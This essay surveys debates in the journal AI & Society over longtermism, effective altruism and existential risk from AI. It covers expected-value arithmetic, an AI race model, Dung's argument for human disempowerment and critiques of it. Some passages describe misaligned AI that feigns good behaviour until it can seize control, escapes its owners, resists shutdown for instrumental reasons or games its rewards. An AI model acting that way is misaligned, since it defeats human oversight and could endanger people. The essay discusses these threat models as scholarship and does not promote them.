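# Longtermism, effective altruism and future AI risk in the journal AI &amp; Society

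## The journal and the ideas under dispute

*AI & Society* is an academic journal on artificial intelligence and its social effects. The publisher Springer launched it in the 1980s, and its contributors include philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists and artists. Some of them argue that the gravest danger from AI will come from future systems that could disempower or even destroy humanity. Others reply that talk of such dangers draws attention and money away from the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

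The dispute concerns both AI and ethics. Arguments for prioritizing future dangers from AI often rest on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources.

### Origins and scope

The journal grew out of worries about what automation would do to work. Its founding chairman, Mike Cooley, was the architect of the Lucas Plan of 1976, in which British aerospace workers proposed socially useful products that their company could make. Cooley feared that automation would reduce skilled judgement to calculation and make the worker an appendage of the machine. Karamjit S. Gill, of the University of Brighton, co-founded the journal, and Springer still named Gill as editor in 2025. In *Architect or Bee?*, an editorial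 in Cooley's honour, Gill (2016) calls Cooley's book of the same name the heart of the journal's evolution. Gill had the idea for the journal while visiting the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1980s. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and fierce critic of AI, and Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, both supported it.

The current description of AI & Society gives its founding year as 1986, but an earlier one gave 1987. Events in both years can explain the difference. According to Gill, Springer launched the journal in July 1986, and a North American inauguration followed at a conference in 1987. The library catalogue Finna dates the first printed issue to July–September 1987.

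The editors ask every contributor for an explicit argument about the social side of technology, but the articles cover a wide range of subjects and follow no single editorial line. The contents list in dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 40*, for 2025, includes articles on religious robots, the Greek postal service and xenophobia in AI systems. In the February 2025 issue alone, Morgan Luck argued that domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad, and Tim Christiaens published a short piece titled "Nationalize AI!"

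The journal has declared extreme risk one of its subjects for at least a decade. In *Transformative engagement*, Gill (2016) listed "AI and existential risk" among the fundamental questions the journal offers a forum to discuss, and wrote of rising concern that people might lose control of computer-based intelligences. The editors' present statement of aims also mentions existential risks, in a sentence about biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience. Neither text defines the term, which may have a looser meaning there than in the philosophical literature. Gill reports that Cooley worried that "we confer life on machines and diminish ourselves", becoming observers of life instead of participants. This is a danger to human character that could occur without anyone dying.

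### What kind of article is it?

A citation to *AI & Society* may refer to a long, peer-reviewed study or to a page and a half of opinion. The journal had a Student Forum for new researchers in 2025, but its 2026 list of sections does not include one. Its main papers are now labelled "Research".

| Format | Normal length | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Research (formerly main papers) | 10,000 words | Peer review |
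| Open Forum | 8,000 words | Peer review |
| Student Forum (in the 2025 list only) | 6,000 words | Formal review, with mentoring from the Advisory Board |
| Curmudgeon Corner | 1,000–1,500 words | Editorial Board |

Research articles need a theoretical grounding and a sound method. Open Forum articles deal with the social impact of new technologies and may take up controversial themes, which the editors want authors to treat with balance. Referees for both formats follow AI & Society's *Notes for Reviewers* in judging whether the paper gives a critical overview of current research, whether its argument is coherent and whether its references are adequate. They then recommend acceptance, minor changes, major revision or rejection. Student Forum papers could describe research still in progress, so their findings are best read as provisional.

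AI & Society's *Guidelines for contributors to the Curmudgeon Corner* describe a contribution as a passionate and well-informed letter to the editor, "not a formal journal article", with an absolute limit of 2,000 words. The current rules allow at most three references and welcome a slightly combative edge. Some good objections fit into 1,000 words, but a columnist has almost no room to document a factual claim, such as the claim that one research agenda deprives another of funding. Such claims need evidence from elsewhere before they count for much. Peer review has limits too, because a referee can check that a conclusion about future AI follows from its premises without being able to know whether the premises are true.

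### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Critics often treat effective altruism, longtermism and future AI risk as a single set of ideas, and there are good historical reasons for that. But effective altruism is a movement, longtermism is a moral view, and future AI risk is a category of danger.

Effective altruists begin by comparing causes to find where a given sum, such as $100, would do the most good. A standard answer from the movement's work on global health is insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleepers from malaria. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell of about $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the good a donor can do in the near future, while granting that some more speculative project might do more good.

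Longtermism extends the comparison to people who do not yet exist. In its weaker form, it is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well, which leaves room for other priorities of similar weight. Strong longtermism makes the far future the overriding concern. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define it by two conditions on the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends money or how someone chooses a career. First, any option that is near-best overall must also be near-best for the far future. Second, any such option must do much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future here starts perhaps 100 years after the decision.

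That is a claim about value, which Greaves and MacAskill call axiological. They also defend a deontic version, about what people ought to do. The step from the first to the second can be challenged, because many moral theories permit people to do less than the best or forbid certain ways of bringing it about. Greaves and MacAskill think the argument holds on any plausible theory of that kind. Mogensen disputes this in *Staking Our Future*, rejecting the principle that high enough stakes make such permissions and prohibitions insignificant. So a person may agree that most of the value at stake lies in the far future and still deny that people have a duty to put it first.

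Existential risk is the narrowest of the three ideas. By the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it is a risk where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) says that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but not an existential disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. By the same test, most present harms from AI, however severe, don't count unless they lead to something irreversible. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if humanity survived.

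The three ideas are linked because extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of most good deeds fade or become impossible to trace after a century. Anyone who wants to do the most good, and who counts everyone who might ever live, therefore has an obvious reason to look at extinction first. *Nick Bostrom An Introduction*, a reading guide to Bostrom's papers, accordingly describes work on existential risk as one strand of effective altruism.

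Effective altruism, longtermism and concern about AI risk overlap, but a person can hold one without the others. A donor who buys bednets because they save the most lives per dollar is an effective altruist and need not be a longtermist. A longtermist may think extinction unlikely and work instead on the values or institutions of a surviving civilisation. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone within 20 years needs no theory about distant generations to find this alarming. About eight billion people are alive now, so cutting the chance of their deaths by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, without counting future generations. This last case matters most for the debate over AI, because objections to longtermism do not apply to it.

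### The expected-value argument

Longtermism adds a reason to care about very small changes in risk. The argument relies on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives.

Bostrom's best-known version, from a 2013 paper, begins with a deliberately modest picture of the future, without space settlement or digital minds. It assumes the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. A billion years is ten million (10⁷) centuries, and with 10⁹ people in each, the total is 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten thousand trillion.

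Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, one chance in a hundred million. The value of the project is then

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

which is a hundred million expected lives, or a hundred times a million. At $4,000 a life, saving that many people with bednets would cost $400 billion, even if the price never rose as the spending grew. For the eight billion people now alive, the same tiny reduction in risk is worth just 80 expected lives. Practically all of the hundred million belong to people who do not exist yet.

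The answer grows with the assumed size of the future population. Greaves and MacAskill use population scenarios from a researcher named Newberry. The right-hand column below shows the result of applying Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ to four of these scenarios and to Bostrom's own figure.

| Scenario | Future lives | Expected lives from a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only, humanity lasting about as long as a typical mammal species | 10¹⁴ | 10⁶ |
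| Bostrom's billion years on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Settlement of the Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
| Settlement of the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| Settlement of the Milky Way with digital minds | 10⁴⁵ | 10³⁷ |

Doubt reduces these estimates surprisingly little. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the estimate. Even without digital minds, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to it. The largest scenario that anyone takes at all seriously therefore determines the total, which some readers will see as a reason to distrust the method.

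The multiplication is trivial. The premises are where people disagree, and there are at least four.

The first disputed idea is that future lives count equally and that it is a loss if they never begin. Greaves and MacAskill start from total utilitarianism, which measures the value of an outcome by adding up everyone's welfare. They argue that their conclusion also holds under several other views about population and about priority for the worse off. But someone who thinks morality is about making people happy, rather than creating more happy people, may see little loss if the 10¹⁶ possible future lives never begin.

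The second is that somebody can estimate the probabilities. No experiment could detect a change of one in a hundred million in the chance of human extinction. If a project's true effect is 10⁻¹² rather than 10⁻⁸, its value drops from a hundred million lives to ten thousand, and if the project accidentally raises the risk, its value is negative and just as enormous.

Third, present action must be able to change the risk, and the benefit must last. Bostrom's figure assumes that if humanity survives this danger, it will last the whole billion years. Suppose instead that every century carries a 10% risk of extinction from all causes combined. Humanity can then expect to survive about nine more centuries, not ten million. With a billion people in each, that makes nine billion future lives, and reducing one century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth about 90 of them. The value has fallen by a factor of a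 million without any change in ethics. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated, and the example above illustrates how much such an estimate can depend on a single input.

The fourth premise is the rule of multiplying a benefit's size by its probability. A person may accept every number above and still deny that a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit outweighs a near-certain smaller one. Greaves and MacAskill admit that their treatment of very small probabilities is controversial and may be essential to their case. They do not say this of their other simplifying assumptions.

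Nothing in the calculation is specific to AI, so it would apply equally well to asteroids or engineered viruses. To reach a conclusion about AI, an author has to show that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on this scale and that people can do something about it now. Those are mostly empirical questions, and the larger the risk turns out to be, the less the argument depends on the 10¹⁶ future lives.

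### The articles in order of date

Authors in *AI & Society* were arguing over these questions before the word "longtermism" was common. The first two articles below appeared several years before Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper.

- **2016:** Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the precipice*, a mathematical model of rival teams hurrying to build powerful AI.
- **2017 (in print 2018):** Baum, *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, a proposal for common ground.
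- **2024 (in print March 2025):** Dung, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a 14-page case for taking the danger seriously.
- **February 2025 issue:** Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, on whether one type of AI system is safer than others.
- **February 2025 issue:** Deepak P, *AI safety: necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*, a three-page critique.
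- **March 2025 issue:** Hristova, Magee and Soldatic, *The problem of alignment*, a 15-page critical study of the attempt to fit AI to human values.

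## Arguments in the journal for taking extreme AI risk seriously

Several contributors to *AI & Society* have argued that AI could cause a catastrophe, which the expected-value calculation does not settle. The earliest of the main articles, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2016), is about how people who all want to avoid a disaster could still cause one. The six-page article grew out of a 2013 technical report of the same title, written by the same authors for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The mathematics below comes from that report.

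### A race in which caution costs speed

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

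A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can win only by cutting its own precautions to just below s − d. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − d, so that is what winning is worth to it. If the rival stays behind instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the rival's expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking does not pay as long as

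s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The rival would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2 to win, which is worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4). If enmity is 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The more capable team wins in both cases, and it takes the extra risk only to keep its rival from overtaking it.

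To study races in general, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

| Teams, enmity and ceiling | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
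|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

The three researchers were surprised to find that ignorance is always the safest condition. Full information is usually the most dangerous, but when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only their own strength.

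More teams generally increase the danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many competitors. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They also suggest that teams should sometimes keep their capabilities secret, though they admit that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

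The model assumes that powerful AI can cause a disaster and that precautions slow development. It therefore shows how competition could increase the danger from such a technology, but does not show that AI is dangerous in the first place. Much of the problem would disappear if precautions also made an AI more useful and so helped a team to win. According to the abstract of the 2016 version, it remains to be seen whether the results hold in more realistic models.

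### Different dangers at different stages

In the race model, "disaster" is just an outcome worth 0. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger 2018) describes several dozen forms it could take. They include only scenarios that would cause human extinction or the end of civilization, and sort them by how advanced the AI is.

Narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, could help a terrorist design many pathogens at once, or power a computer virus that attacks critical infrastructure. "Young" AI is slightly more able than humans and has begun to improve itself. Its owners can still switch it off, so it may need to escape and gain power quickly, whatever its final goal. "Mature" AI already controls the world, and the danger comes from what it does with that control, or from a war between two such systems.

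Turchin and Denkenberger also classify each scenario by who or what would cause it, such as a careless programmer, a company chasing profit, the AI itself or an arms race. This shows where to aim prevention and suggests that a single remedy is unlikely to work for all the dangers. But they leave the relative probabilities to future work, and every disaster on their long list could be very improbable.

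They suppose that about 100 teams are trying to build general AI and that all will succeed within two years of each other. If the finishing dates are evenly spread, the typical gap between one team and the next is about seven days. This estimate is a guess, but in the race model a lead as small as a week would push the leading team to cut precautions.

### Dung's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Leonard Dung thought that most arguments for extreme AI risk were too informal to convince critics, or even to give them a clear target. Dung (2025), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, therefore sets one out as a chain of premises:

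1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI by then, someone will.
3. If people build such AI, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it will pursue goals its designers did not intend.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If capable AI tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

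Disempowerment means losing the ability to decide one's own future, as chimpanzees have lost it to humans. Dung thinks extinction is its most likely form. The definition requires the AI to use its power over people, so it excludes Robert Sparrow's worry about a benevolent superintelligence that could dominate people but doesn't. Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried, so the fifth premise is true almost by definition, apart from the date. The other four premises need support.

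**Such AI is possible by 2100.** Humans dominate other mammals because of their superior cognitive abilities, and Dung expects that AI with a similar advantage could dominate humans. Superiority in a few fields that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion, might be enough without superintelligence, especially since people could run hundreds of thousands of copies of one system. Dung bases the date mainly on the steady improvement of language models as developers made them larger, and uses a forecast that the computing power available for training will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. Dung concedes that a nuclear war or some other collapse could stop this progress.

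**Someone will build powerful AI.** Companies and armies have strong reasons to want the most powerful AI they can get, and more of them will be able to build it as ideas spread and computing becomes cheaper. Treaties have restrained the use of nuclear weapons, but AI may be harder to restrain, because nuclear programmes are huge and visible, add little to economic growth, and produce weapons that nobody doubts are dangerous. If a weaker AI tried and failed to seize power, governments might be frightened into a ban, but Dung replies that progress may be too abrupt for a useful warning and that a clever system might wait until it was confident of winning.

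**Some powerful AI will be misaligned.** Designers have to specify what they want, which is hard because human goals are complex and sometimes inconsistent. They then have to make sure the AI keeps to those goals in situations unlike its training. Engineers now fix such failures by trial and error, but they would get no second attempt once a system had taken control. A misaligned system may also behave well on purpose until it can take control. Many groups may build powerful AI, and all of them would have to align it correctly.

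Dung allows that a more hopeful outcome is possible, in which the lessons from weaker systems carry over and the first powerful aligned AI then holds back any dangerous ones. But Dung points out that this would require a lot, including a responsible first builder and an AI strong enough to stop all the others.

**Some misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.** Here Dung relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any goal. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them if nobody could switch it off. Humans reduced the number of gorillas without aiming to, because they wanted space to live.

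Dung invites readers to supply their own probabilities. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 50% each, the result is about 6%. These are lower limits, since humanity might lose control in some other way.

### People now alive

None of Dung's premises is longtermist. Dung notes that if the conclusion is true, misaligned AI is one of the most likely causes of death for children born today. Dung adds that the loss may be much worse if a large and valuable future would otherwise have followed.

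A catastrophe before 2100 would also fall within what Greaves and MacAskill call the near future. But the appeal to people now alive weakens if the danger comes late in the century, because many of them will have died of other causes by then.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from outside the journal, describes the institute's work on AI as complementary to its work on longtermism but not reliant on it. The agenda suggests that standard cost-benefit reasoning might justify the same focus.

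### The objection from power-seeking

The weakest link is probably the step from "power would be useful" to "AI will try to take it from everyone". In June 2026, outside the journal, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenged that step and discussed Dung by name. Thorstad separates three claims that authors often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** things such as power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
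- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Dung defines instrumental convergence as something close to Goal Realization, but the argument depends on a claim about what AI will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI might likewise have several goals, each limiting how it pursues the others.

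Dung anticipated a version of this objection, and answers that current training methods, which reward a system for one specified result, may produce single-minded optimizers. Even if they don't, Dung adds, few of the goals an AI could have involve human wellbeing.

Thorstad responds that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To endanger humanity, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Known failures are far less extreme. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them.

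Thorstad expects systems that understand language to make fewer such mistakes, and draws on an article in *AI & Society*. In it, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, are easier to align and interpret, and so reduce the risk of catastrophe. To illustrate, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

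This is weak evidence because a chatbot's answer mostly tests its ability to reason about ethics, which Dung had already distinguished from the motivation to act on that reasoning. The actions of AI agents are more informative. In 2026, some agents broke into outside computer systems during security tests, though this is far less extreme than trying to disempower humanity.

Thorstad has a stronger reply to arguments that count possible goals. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing, such as robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, than to help her. That doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her, because upbringing and moral learning do not pick values at random. Thorstad directs this reply at a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open and therefore avoiding shutdown. It applies just as well to Dung's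 point that only a small share of possible goals involve human wellbeing.

Thorstad also shows how easily the theorem's conclusion changes by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same reasoning most agents should choose to go there. If that seems absurd, counting options is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent will do. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also examined how much such theorems can establish about existential risk.

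### What survives the objection

Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, not that it is false. On Dung's probabilistic reading, a reader can respond by lowering the probability of one premise. If the reader assigns 80% to each of the first three premises and 10% to the claim that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, the result is still about a 5% chance of losing control of the future, which is very high.

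Dung's argument also relies on a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about what a wide range of agents would do, while Dung needs only one capable system that tries to overcome humanity. But if most powerful AI is well behaved, a lone dangerous system would have to overcome the other systems as well as humanity, which makes it harder to build one that is "capable" in Dung's strong sense.

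Dung's second argument does not rely on instrumental convergence. If small groups can eventually build such AI, some may deliberately set it against humanity, out of malice, for fun or in the hope of ruling everyone else. This argument depends on how widely the technology spreads and how well governments can control it.

Catastrophe may not require a power-seeking AI. In the Open Forum article *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explicitly assumes that nobody builds insatiable agents, that power starts out divided among many people and institutions, and that change is slow enough for humans to follow. Disaster could still come from familiar harms that make each other worse. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, disinformation could make it harder to agree on a response, and repeated cyberattacks could exhaust the institutions that deal with them. Wealthy people who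 can buy protection might see little need to act.

Bales describes several ways this could become permanent. A few people or states might gain lasting control through surveillance and autonomous weapons. Or competition might lead companies and governments to hand over one decision after another to AI, until systems pursuing crude targets such as economic output run most of society and nobody can withdraw without losing out to rivals. A weakened society would also be easier for a power-seeking AI to take over. Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. The argument survives Thorstad's objection, but only by relying on a long series of social failures, any of which people might prevent.

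Armstrong and colleagues, Turchin and Denkenberger, Dung, and Bales defend taking extreme AI risk seriously, but they do not argue for longtermism or effective altruism by name. Bales comes closest in vocabulary, defining catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but the dictatorships and wars the article describes would also be terrible for the people living through them.

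Longtermists depend on these arguments more than the arguments depend on longtermism. Thorstad observes that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If the case for that risk fails, they lose one of their main examples of how people today could improve the far future, and the case for spending the same resources on poverty, global health and the present harms of AI becomes stronger.

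## Arguments that future risk displaces justice and serves power

Many critics do not deny that extreme AI risk exists, but they object to prioritizing it. They complain that longtermists give weight to speculative future people at the expense of people AI harms now, that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to base priorities on them, and that talk of extinction gives authority to wealthy donors and AI companies. A reader can accept any one of these complaints and reject the others.

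*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023), in *AI & Society*, raises a different objection, that even a superintelligence that treated people well would be a disaster. Sparrow never mentions longtermism or effective altruism, but other critics attack them by name in *Radical Philosophy*, *First Monday*, and the blog of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Some of these critics begin with where the ideas came from.

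### TESCREAL and the origins of longtermism

In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace concern about existential risk from AI to the ideological history these movements share.

The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) recounts part of the same history. As a graduate student, Nick Bostrom joined an email list run by the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who believe that genetic engineering, AI and nanotechnology will let people overcome disease and ageing and transcend the human condition. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and began to restate the movement's ideas for analytic philosophers. Crary reads the "potential" in Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk as humanity's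 potential to become posthuman.

This history doesn't refute the arguments, because neither Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives nor Dung's case for AI risk depends on transhumanism.

The history is more useful for asking what an author wants to save. In a 2024 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest preparing "heirs" in case humans die out: humanoid robots that imitate our best characteristics. This would do little to satisfy someone who wants to prevent extinction so that people can go on living.

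### Future people and people harmed now

Jecker and colleagues (2024) argue in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that existential risk makes headlines and so diverts attention from AI's immediate threats. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on the journal's BMJ blog, grants that the trillions of people who may live in the future also count, but argues that ethics is more than arithmetic. It prioritises a minimally good life for everyone alive now, fairer shares of wealth and power across the world, and attention to the ways AI oppresses people.

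In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used survey experiments to test whether attention really shifts away from immediate harms. The moral complaint doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly cuts off a million poor families, and repairing it would cost as much as a project that lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸. On Bostrom's assumptions, the project is worth a hundred million expected lives, so the calculation strongly favours it. But the calculation leaves out the fact that the agency has wronged those families and owes them a remedy.

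The standard argument for longtermism gives every life the same weight, and the future total is larger only because there may be many more people. Critics sometimes dispute a different premise. The review article *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes longtermism as the view that the lives of all possible future people are more valuable than those of people now living, which could suggest that longtermists value a present person less than a future one. It would be better to criticise the practice of adding up everyone's interests and favouring the larger total.

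A harsher critic, B. V. E. Hyde, calls it "utter folly" to think that anyone could have obligations about what happens a million years from now. This goes too far. Distant effects are harder to predict, but the people they harm matter just as much. If a company buried poison in a container that was certain to leak in ten thousand years, the deaths it caused would be as bad as if it leaked tomorrow.

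Longtermists can also appeal to justice, because future people cannot vote, sue or protest, which makes them easy to exploit. The philosophers Jacob Barrett and Andreas Schmidt argue that justice and democracy conflict with longtermism less than they seem. Because Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers permanent tyranny, a longtermist has a reason to defend elections and courts today and to oppose AI surveillance that could keep a dictator in power.

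The overlap is only partial. On this reasoning, the million families get help only if helping them also improves the far future, and many injustices are terrible for their victims without changing the course of history. Strong longtermism has trouble with such cases if it is a view about what people ought to do. The weaker version can accept that some duties to living people come first. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe within 20 years can reject the contrast between present and future people, because the catastrophe would also kill people whom AI harms now.

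### Can anyone know the probabilities?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil published their review in a different journal, *AI and Ethics*, but it discusses several papers from *AI & Society*, including Dung's. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and narrowed the rest to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

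Many authors estimate the probability of events that have never happened. Several relied on a 2018 survey in which experts gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. In a work separate from his classification with Denkenberger, Turchin put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5%. He also assumed that it would be an existential risk as soon as it existed, and this assumption matters much more than the 5% estimate.

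Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesses seem objective. Saying that a measure would cut the risk by a certain percentage is also an implicit instruction to adopt it. They found that almost no paper discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and political stability. One exception was an earlier article by David Thorstad, who argued that slowing hardware growth and falling research productivity made an intelligence explosion unlikely. AI has become far more capable since then, so his argument needs newer evidence, but his demand that extraordinary claims have extraordinary support still seems fair.

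The review is a close reading of the papers' assumptions and does not test the accuracy of their forecasts. It can show that an estimate is poorly supported, but not that it is too high. If an estimate of 5% is poorly supported, the true probability could be 0.1% or 40%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies to people who dismiss the danger. The title means that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. The author also asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, since good regulation has to deal with both.

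The reply works well for moderately large probabilities. An estimate of 1% to 20% for the chance that AI kills everyone is very rough, but even 1% is far too high to ignore, so precautions are justified without a more precise figure. The reply works much less well for a project whose value depends on changing the risk by 10⁻⁸, because the conclusion rests almost entirely on a number nobody can check.

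Uncertainty about remedies is a more serious problem than uncertainty about the danger. Founding a careful AI company to make the technology safer also adds a competitor, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors usually mean more danger. So a high estimate of the risk does not show which projects deserve money, or even which do more good than harm.

In a footnote, Sparrow asks why some imaginable technologies cause public alarm and others don't. Nobody worries that genetically modified, super-intelligent tapirs will displace humanity, though creating them looks no more impossible than creating superintelligent AI. It is fair to ask for evidence that AI is different. But companies are spending enormous sums to build more capable AI and have made rapid progress, and nobody has made comparable progress towards superintelligent tapirs.

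### Experts, donors and companies

If the evidence leaves so much room for judgement, it matters whose judgement people follow. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) examines how the public came to connect AI with danger, using Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. It draws on the theory of the social amplification of risk, which describes how experts, the media and others can strengthen or weaken a warning as it spreads. The reaction can then have further effects, such as new regulation, higher insurance costs or a loss of trust in institutions.

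Neri and Cozman found that the public image of AI risk was mostly about existential risk, a topic that became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. That October, Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", and in December the BBC reported a similar warning from Stephen Hawking. Neri and Cozman concluded that experts' public statements, rather than disasters, had so far driven the perception of risk. The secondary effects included new companies and institutes.

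The study supports the claim that a few prominent people helped to set the terms of the debate. It doesn't show that they were wrong, since a warning has to come before the disaster to be useful. Twitter users are a poor sample of the public, and a burst of posts about a warning shows that people noticed it but not whether they believed it. Neri and Cozman note that tracing how the perception of risk spread would require further study of the network.

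Prominent figures also influenced where money went. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, an article in *Economy and Society*, describes how the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority. Its staff talked informally with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about AI. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, credited an open letter and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with changing his view. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom or the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

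Others at the foundation noted that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs. The foundation took what it calls a "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failed grants for the sake of a few great successes.

People who worry about AI advise a donor, the donor pays for research on that worry, and the researchers become the next group of experts to give advice. This makes agreement within the field weaker evidence that the danger is serious, since people who thought it negligible had less reason to join. The pattern isn't evidence of bad faith, because a new field has to start with whoever has studied the question.

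In *Radical Philosophy*, Crary (2023) lists large grants to organisations connected with William MacAskill, including fifteen million dollars to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advises. Journalists have accused longtermists of enriching themselves by indulging donors' techno-utopian fantasies while ignoring where the donors' wealth came from. Crary considers this criticism correct but "desperately incomplete". That seems right, because even a full list of the donors would have no bearing on the philosophical argument.

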